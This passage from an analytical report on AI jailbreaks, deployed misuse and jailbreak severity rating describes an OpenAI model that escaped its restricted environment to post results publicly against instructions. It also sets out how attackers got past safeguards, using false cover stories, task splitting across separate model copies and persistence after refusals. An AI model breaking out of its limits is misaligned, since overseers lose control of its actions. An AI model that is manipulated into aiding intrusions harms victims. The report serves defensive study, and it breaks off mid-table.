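New uses have exposed failures more directly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the task instructions said to post them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its restricted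 environment, found one and posted the results on GitHub.

Earlier models had stopped when they met such restrictions. They would have passed a test of whether the restrictions held, but only because they didn't keep trying long enough to find the weakness. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, and trained them to do better. A new monitor examines the whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately, and can pause the work. OpenAI then restored limited access, and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

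These failures came from the model's own actions rather than from a user seeking forbidden help, but a filter that checks one message at a time can similarly miss a harmful project that a user splits across several messages. OpenAI gives examples but no failure rates, so its account shows that old tests can miss failures that arise in new uses. It doesn't show how often this happens.

### Rapid response

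If developers can't prevent every jailbreak, they can try to repair safeguards quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed a method for doing this from only a few examples of a new attack. The developer first has to notice the attack. A language model then writes many variations of it, a step called "jailbreak proliferation". The developer fine-tunes a filter on these variations to block the whole family of attacks instead of a few exact prompts.

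In the 2024 tests, this made the attacks succeed much less often, including ones that differed from the examples, and blocked only modestly more harmless requests. The proliferation step was important for generalising to new attempts. However, these results come from a benchmark, and an attacker on a live service could study the repaired filter and look for attacks it still misses.

Later systems, such as Anthropic's classifiers, use a similar idea, and developers can retrain those classifiers by editing their rules. OpenAI's quick repairs to GPT-5.6 stopped known jailbreaks, but the UK AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks like them. This suggests that fast repairs work better against particular attacks than against the underlying weakness.

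After each repair, the developer should rerun older attacks, because retraining a filter on new examples can make it worse at recognising old ones. The developer should also check whether the filter now blocks harmless requests more often.

### How long a system stays exposed

Suppose a new universal jailbreak appears 60 days after each fix, and the developer takes 10 days to detect and fix it. The system is then exposed for 10 days in every 70, or about 14% of the time. In general, if *T* is the time from a fix to the next jailbreak, *D* the time to detect it and *F* the time to fix it, the exposed share is

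(*D* + *F*) / (*T* + *D* + *F*)

Suppose detection takes eight of the 10 days and the fix takes two. If the developer cut detection to two days, the system would be exposed for four days in every 64, or about 6% of the time. To get the same result with eight-day detection, the developer would have to make jailbreaks so hard to find that a new one appeared only 150 days after each fix, which could be much more difficult than speeding up detection.

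The difference is even greater when skilled attackers can break a system quickly. Suppose attackers as skilled as the UK institute's experts, with the same access, searched constantly, and each fix took 10 days. The 40-fold increase in the institute's search times, from 10 minutes to seven hours, would lower the exposed share only from 99.9% to 97%. The developer would have to detect and fix each jailbreak within seven hours to lower it to 50%.

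Real attackers don't all search constantly, and they usually have less access than the institute's experts. The calculation also counts every exposed day as equally dangerous. A jailbreak known to one person can do less harm than one posted on social media, so detection matters most in the days before an attack spreads.

Faster detection protects better against long projects than against single questions. Someone who needs one answer can get it on the first day, but an attacker who needs a month of repeated help can't finish during a four-day gap and would have to find another jailbreak or wait for one. In the example, faster detection makes each gap shorter but slightly more frequent, rising from 5.2 to 5.7 a year, because the next search starts sooner, and only greater resistance to jailbreaks would make gaps rarer.

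The formula also assumes that the developer eventually detects every jailbreak. If an attacker keeps one secret and evades monitoring, the system remains exposed until some other change happens to block it. Reports from outsiders can shorten this period. Downloaded copies of an open-weight model remain exposed permanently once a working jailbreak becomes public.

### Designing a long-term study

To measure change over time, evaluators need to keep the requests and the grader fixed, record exactly which model version they test, and update the attacks. They can run both old and new attacks on both old and new models to tell whether the attacks have improved or the model's safeguards have weakened, as in this invented example.

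| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attacks | 10% | 4% |
| This year's attacks | 30% | 15% |

The full table shows that the new model resists both sets of attacks better, and that last year's model has become less safe to keep using because attackers have improved. If evaluators tested each model only with the attacks of its own year, they would report a rise from 10% to 15% and wrongly conclude that the safeguards had weakened. The full comparison requires continued access to the old model, which developers often withdraw.

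In version 1.0 of MLCommons' benchmark, released in 2026, 11.08% of answers were unsafe without an attack and 18.65% with one. That gap of 7.57 percentage points is much smaller than the 19.81 points in the 2025 draft, but MLCommons revised its method between the two versions, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the models improved. MLCommons could learn more by grading saved answers from the earlier test with the new grader.

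Evaluators should also choose the requests before they know which ones fail. If a model fails at random on 20% of runs, and a developer builds a test from 200 conversations in which it failed, the same model would fail in only about 40 of them on a second run, which would look like an 80% improvement. Similarly, when Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on conversations they had selected for harmful behaviour, delusional replies fell to 50.3%, from 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. Differences between the API and the original chat service may explain part of the drop. A developer that builds tests from incidents, as OpenAI did, should therefore rerun the old version alongside the new one instead of comparing the new version with the recorded failures.

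A version record should include the date, interface, settings and any outer filters as well as the model's name, because results for the same named model can vary. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times more often in the ChatGPT interface than through the API. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) likewise warns that testing a model only in its default state can miss weaknesses that appear in others. Evaluators should also repeat a sample of tests between announced releases to catch silent updates.

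Detecting small changes also requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need about 2,300 independent attempts on each version. To test long conversations, they should put the same request after histories of several lengths, and use both neutral and realistic histories. Otherwise they can't tell whether a model failed because the conversation was long or because of what the user had said in it.

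## Misuse observed in deployed systems

Threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they have found and stopped, are evidence of what attackers have done, whereas red-teaming can only suggest what they might do. Security companies, journalists and academics have also published cases of their own.

### An espionage campaign run with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which the attackers took passwords and internal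 data.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes checking its findings and approving the attack.

Claude's training to refuse was the safeguard that failed. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave these to separate copies of Claude that couldn't see the wider plan. A false story that makes a model comply is a jailbreak in the broad sense, but an attacker who splits up a task may not need a jailbreak.

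The operation's sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. It later improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

The attackers had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as a discovery. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's estimate of how much work the model did.

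A later campaign linked to Russia did more documented damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group stole over 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, as Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. In July, Microsoft had described the group's method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi users, so part of Anthropic's account has outside support.

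### Projects spread over many sessions

The same Anthropic report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Its members hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed their purpose.

Anthropic found the group during an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a working weapon. It banned the accounts and has since launched classifiers for explosives and weapons development. But the ban can't remove the simulation tools the group had already built, which run without Claude.

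A benchmark would count every blocked request as a success for the safeguards, but the group needed only enough answers to continue the project and could do some of the remaining work itself.

In another case, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military applications. Most of the work was finding suppliers, requesting prices and filling in tender documents. Anthropic acknowledges that such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. But the user also had Claude help write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Identifying the purpose of the price requests therefore required reviewing the account's other activity, not just filtering those requests.

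### A block, a ban and a quick return

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work is dual use, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, and the alarm led investigators to a larger operation, a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks.

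The operator regained access within days. The platform's developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer described as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit later chikungunya research papers, whose authors described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

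Blocking can still reduce the help users get if it leads them to use a weaker model. A researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the researcher gained little beyond clerical help with data analysis and study design. This benefit of the safeguards would disappear if a competitor offered a model as capable as Anthropic's stronger ones with fewer restrictions.

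### Cases that outsiders noticed

Developers don't always discover misuse themselves. In *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes an account of research by the Israeli company Gambit Security. An unknown hacker asked Claude to find and exploit weaknesses in Mexican government networks and to automate data theft. Claude first warned the hacker about malicious intent, but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on those networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts. A test that recorded only Claude's first response would have counted this conversation as safe.

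Anthropic also needed a tip to find a Russian influence operation that used Claude to write material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic then removed the account and built automated detection for similar behaviour.

*Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Malbear Labs uncovered a case in which an attacker used a jailbroken DeepSeek agent. When attackers run an open-weight model like DeepSeek's on their own machines, the developer has no conversations to review, and investigators depend on traces left on the victim's or attacker's systems.

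Cisco studied hackers' chat logs with AI. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), skilled hackers benefited from AI, while novices struggled to get beyond building tools. But one hacker, whom Cisco took to be a novice or intermediate programmer, used an AI-assisted system to scan 9,180 computers and steal passwords and source code from 54 of them. Logs like these are useful because they include people who got little from AI, whereas Anthropic's reports concentrate on notable cases.

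### Boko Haram and Russian-speaking criminals

In their August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram was training members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals had already used jailbreaks.

The Boko Haram claim comes from a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, published on July 10, 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. They said that foreign jihadists had visited camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders to use and jailbreak chatbots. About 30 to 50 people attended one session. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

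The former members said the chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attacks. Trained users then tried to get around the refusal, asked the outside trainers for help or switched accounts. A test with one attacker and one account leaves out this kind of organised persistence.

The interviews are fairly strong evidence that the training took place and that some users got past refusals. Members of two rival factions gave similar accounts and named different jihadist contacts as their trainers. DW also reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, saw extremists on Telegram sharing prompts and ways to get the answers they wanted.

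The evidence is much weaker on how much the chatbots helped. Interviewees credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but they were recalling events from up to several years earlier, and a fighter may not know what the group could have learned elsewhere. Juelich did not measure the uplift or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the use described in the study continued until at least mid-2025, so the study can't show whether the same methods would work against the safeguards of late 2026. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the AI use they described involved conventional weapons.

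Several reports fit the claim about Russian cybercriminals, but some are stronger evidence than others. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company banned accounts used to develop malware. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because their users had posted evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for such groups. This is direct evidence of criminal misuse, though not necessarily of jailbreaking.

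The clearest example is a fraud campaign described in Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker's Fraud Campaign* (2026). Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found that one Russian speaker had used a jailbroken Gemini model to attack 29 website accounts and plan a cryptocurrency fraud aimed at followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory.

A third report depends largely on a seller's own advertising. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* describes a Russian-speaking criminal called Trim, who posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude on a forum in March and offered a hacking tool based on it in June. Such posts show interest in jailbreaks, but sellers have reason to exaggerate how well their products work. The security company Bitsight found that criminals' talk about jailbreaks was largely unverified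 and that the methods often failed.

Together, these reports support the claim that at least one Russian-speaking criminal used a jailbreak in a real campaign, but they don't show how common this is.

### What a review of accounts can catch

A real-time filter has to decide quickly, usually from one conversation. Investigators can compare weeks of activity across linked accounts, which helps when the harmful purpose is clear only from the combined activity.

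*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers listed the attack techniques each account used Claude for and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm.

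The Chinese espionage group scored 100, but it used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it linked the techniques into an operation that Claude could carry out with little supervision. A system that only counts suspicious techniques would miss this difference, so Anthropic is developing ways to detect long sequences of autonomous actions.

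One serious weakness of account review is that it can be too slow. Anthropic describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A review completed the next day would be too late to stop that attack, though it could prevent their next one.

An account also may not correspond to a person. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, and used one for about three weeks. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations. In both cases the attackers' requests appeared under the names of legitimate customers. In another case, more than a dozen unrelated people shared one reseller's account, so an investigator could easily mistake several people's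 projects for one person's plan.

### What ten detected cases leave unknown

Suppose a developer publishes ten cases of misuse. The total would be about 12 or 13 if it detects 80% of all cases and about 1,000 if it detects 1%, but the ten published cases would look the same.

They also don't show how often the safeguards work. If ten attackers succeeded, the safeguards failed half the time if 20 people tried, but almost never if 100,000 did. To calculate a failure rate, outsiders would need to know how many people tried, including those who gave up after a refusal. Martin points out that Anthropic's September report gives no broader figures on the scale of the misuse the company detects.

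That report describes a 30-day search of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 biology research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is partial because the search could include only users whom Anthropic had connected with those institutions.

Published cases can also mislead readers about which kinds of misuse are common, because some kinds are easier to detect. For example, if a developer detected most long campaigns but very few people who asked a single harmful question, its published cases could make long campaigns seem more common than they are relative to single questions.

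| | Long campaigns | Single questions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 10 | 100 |
| Share detected | 90% | 1% |
| Detected cases | 9 | 1 |

Nine of the ten detected cases are long campaigns, although single questions make up 91% of the misuse. A developer that designed its safeguards around the detected cases would focus on the rarer kind of misuse. That might still be right if campaigns did far more harm, but the developer couldn't tell whether they do from the detected cases alone.

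Better detection can also make misuse appear to worsen. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed, but they also saw more attackers asking for help with working inside networks they had already entered. The study included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. If investigators recorded serious cases more thoroughly, the sample would overrepresent them.

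Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. A company might leave out an embarrassing failure or favour a dramatic case that makes its investigators look good, and readers have no list of unpublished cases to compare with the published ones.

Only one case in that report involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, and it was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Researchers, not criminals, found the Fable 5 bypass that prompted the US government to intervene. There could be so few cases because the safeguards are strong, because attackers had had little time with the newest models, or because Anthropic failed to detect some misuse.

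Misuse of open-weight models on private machines is even harder to count. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to help build software for targeting air defences, then connected the software to another model on an internal network. Anthropic learned of the second model only because the researcher was also using Claude, and someone who used only the private model would not have appeared in its records.

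Comparing two separate searches for misuse could give a rough idea of how much each one misses. Suppose a developer finds ten cases, outside investigators find eight, and two cases are on both lists. The developer has found a quarter of the outsiders' cases, so if the searches are independent, its ten cases are probably about a quarter of the total, which would be 40. In practice, both searches tend to find the most conspicuous attackers, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate would usually be too low. The developer would also have to record its own findings before it received any tips, because otherwise a case that outsiders reported to it would count as one that both had found.

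## The Fable 5 suspension and the rating of jailbreaks

In June 2026 a jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to one of the most capable AI models on the market. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time the government had used export controls on an AI model. Officials and Anthropic, the model's developer, disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no common scale for comparing their judgements.

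### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are built on the same model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Everyone else got Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards the company had applied to any model. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

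Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that thousands of hours of red-teaming before the launch, by the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams, found no universal jailbreak. CNAS, citing the model's safety documentation, reports that AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked for only some kinds of harmful request, but they give different impressions of how much effort an expert needed to jailbreak the model.

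Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter article, calls this an "alleged" jailbreak. Anthropic said on June 12 that every potential jailbreak it had received was harmless or minor.

A report from Amazon had far greater consequences. Amazon's researchers had found a way to use prompts to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the report. CNAS writes that officials also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one.

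At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

### Two readings of the Amazon report

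According to CNAS, the administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix it and disable access to the model. Officials worried that a jailbreak could give malicious users offensive cyber capabilities. That concern was reasonable in principle, because Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 and only the safeguards keep them from the public. A technique that works on a few simple flaws might also work on much harder ones.

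Anthropic replied that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. In wider tests over the next two weeks, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic asked to reproduce the exploit did so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's weakest. Katie Moussouris, a security expert known for her work on bug bounties, also reviewed parts of the Amazon report, and Resilient Cyber cites her in support of Anthropic's interpretation.

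These tests are good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could do. If Amazon's researchers tried it only on code with easy-to-find flaws, the results would look the same whether or not it also unlocked Fable 5's stronger abilities. A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't. If the jailbroken Fable 5 found many of them, officials would have been right to worry. Anthropic says the jailbreak did not expose any capabilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparisons cover only the flaws in the report.

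### Guardrails that nobody can bypass

Anthropic also objected to the standard the directive implied. If one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, a developer can offer a model only if nobody can bypass its guardrails at all. Anthropic suspects that no company can achieve this, and said the same standard would essentially stop leading developers from releasing new models.

Resilient Cyber supports this with a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US standards agency NIST. Vassilev's paper, published in June 2026, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal mathematics, to AI guardrails. It concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. According to the newsletter, this is because people can phrase a request in infinitely many ways, which a finite set of rules can't cover.

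That explanation is too simple, because a single rule can cover infinitely many requests. A filter that blocks every message, for instance, would stop every jailbreak. But a useful model has to answer harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, so its safeguards need a very precise boundary between the two. CNAS points out that classifiers only approximate this boundary from their training examples. Better examples make the approximation more accurate, but some errors remain for attackers to find.

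The proof is a strong argument against demanding perfect guardrails, but it doesn't show that any particular guardrails are good enough. It establishes that a bypass exists without establishing how long one takes to find or how much it unlocks. Officials could accept the proof and still require that a jailbreak take an expert several weeks to develop, or that it unlock nothing beyond what other tools offer. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was likewise to make universal jailbreaks very hard to develop, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and catch successful attacks quickly through monitoring. To help with that monitoring, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days.

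### The repair and the return

Mythos 5 came back first, even though it has fewer safeguards. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore it for a group of US organisations. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, says they operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had made "significant progress". The order of return makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the underlying model, since Anthropic could limit Mythos 5 to known users.

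The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the few answers it lets through may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

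A 99% block rate would be modest protection if the remaining answers were useful. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 tries. The 99% figure also applies only to a technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to block. FAR.AI's search in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that doesn't show that the classifier would block other narrow techniques. The search was for jailbreaks that work on most requests in a domain, so a narrow one like Amazon's wouldn't have counted.

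The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this increase but didn't say how large it was. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead.

Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so a person who tries the Amazon technique on Fable 5 may get much the same help from the weaker model. If Anthropic is right that the technique unlocked nothing special, the repair took very little away from attackers, while programmers lost some access to the better model. The repair was worth more if officials were right that the technique could have unlocked stronger abilities.

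Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The department had issued the directive, and CAISI's praise for the old safeguards, as Anthropic summarises it, supports the company's view that the department overreacted. But strong safeguards can still have one serious gap, so the praise doesn't settle the argument about the Amazon technique.

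Anthropic also made promises to get the controls lifted. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to support the tests.

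Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The standard they applied is unclear, since governments had not agreed on when a jailbreak justifies action. Outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier, the promises or a second look at the evidence changed officials' minds. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

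### Four categories of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list sorts requests into four categories by how much they favour attackers over defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
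| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

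The categories don't neatly separate attackers from defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some techniques on the prohibited list, such as evading detection software to test whether it works. It blocks these techniques anyway because they appear often in real attacks and can do great harm. Professional testers do most of the things on the high-risk list every day, and only their authorisation distinguishes them from criminals. A classifier can't verify that authorisation from the conversation, so Anthropic plans to rely on access controls for these testers.

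The safety margin consists mostly of low-risk requests, with some benign ones. Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Resilient Cyber reports running into the margin while using Fable 5 to look for recent jailbreak research for its article. The classifier intervened, and Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic can narrow such a margin later, as it did for biology.

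Finding software flaws appears in two of the categories. Anthropic wants to allow it when other widely available models could find the same flaw, because defenders then gain more from fixing it than attackers gain from learning about it. It wants to block Fable 5 from finding complex flaws that usually only top experts can find. This aim is sensible but hard to put into practice, because a request to check a program looks the same whether the program contains an easy flaw, a hard one or none. The answer gives more information, but to sort it correctly the classifier would also need information about what other models can find, which changes with every major release.

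By these categories, the Amazon technique went beyond the safety margin. Anthropic described it as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work, which fits the search for simple flaws. But the Amazon report also included one exploit, and Anthropic lists writing exploits as high-risk dual use and says it blocks their automatic generation. The exploit therefore looks like a real failure of the safeguards, though apparently a harmless one, since every other model Anthropic tested could write it too. Anthropic and the government needed a way to discuss whether a safeguard had failed and, separately, whether an attacker had gained anything.

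### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below it.

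Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if they misuse it |
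| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

Capability gain depends on how much security expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, an attacker still needs an expert to identify those two, which lowers the capability gain score.

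Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, unless the capability gain is zero. In that case, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak revealed a single critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was otherwise narrow and unreliable. They might also raise it if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or if attackers could combine it with another one. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

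### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the zero-gain rule with a hypothetical case in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021.

In two versions of the example, this happens in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find Log4Shell at that point. An attacker would learn a way into a huge number of systems before anyone could defend them, so the jailbreak is serious. In the third version, it happens today, when the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The attacker gains nothing from the model's answer, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, although the model does the same thing in all three versions.

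The rule would have shifted the Fable 5 dispute to how much capability the Amazon technique added, but would not have resolved it. By Anthropic's tests, the technique had no capability gain, since other models produced the same answers, and would be rated CJS-0. Officials could have replied that the gain depends on everything the technique might unlock, including answers that Amazon's researchers never asked for. The scale would at least have made this disagreement clear and shown that a test on harder flaws could settle it.

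### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

The resemblance is unsurprising because the two groups of companies overlap. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists the group's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's proposal comes from a broader group of companies than the draft Anthropic announced, whose named partners did not include OpenAI or Meta. But the Forum is still an industry group, and it doesn't include xAI or DeepSeek, whose models did badly in FAR.AI's tests.

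Ferreira doesn't name discoverability, the fourth axis in Anthropic's draft, as a criterion. Ease of deployment could cover part of it, since attackers can deploy a technique more easily once someone has posted it online. But a system that rated only how easy a technique is to use, and not how easy it is to find, would give it the same score before and after someone posted it on social media.

While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS published a third set of criteria, which would rate jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality resembles breadth, unlocks resembles capability gain, and diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, distinguishes jailbreaks that work for one question from those that last through a conversation or a long agent task. This is a useful addition because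 serious help with a cyberattack usually takes many steps, and AISI needed days rather than hours to extend its Fable 5 jailbreak to agent tasks.

### Problems with adding up scores

A single total score can hide the difference between a jailbreak that gives a few people dangerous help and one that gives many people trivial help. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4.

| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
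|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert technique known to one team | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Public trick of little use | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |

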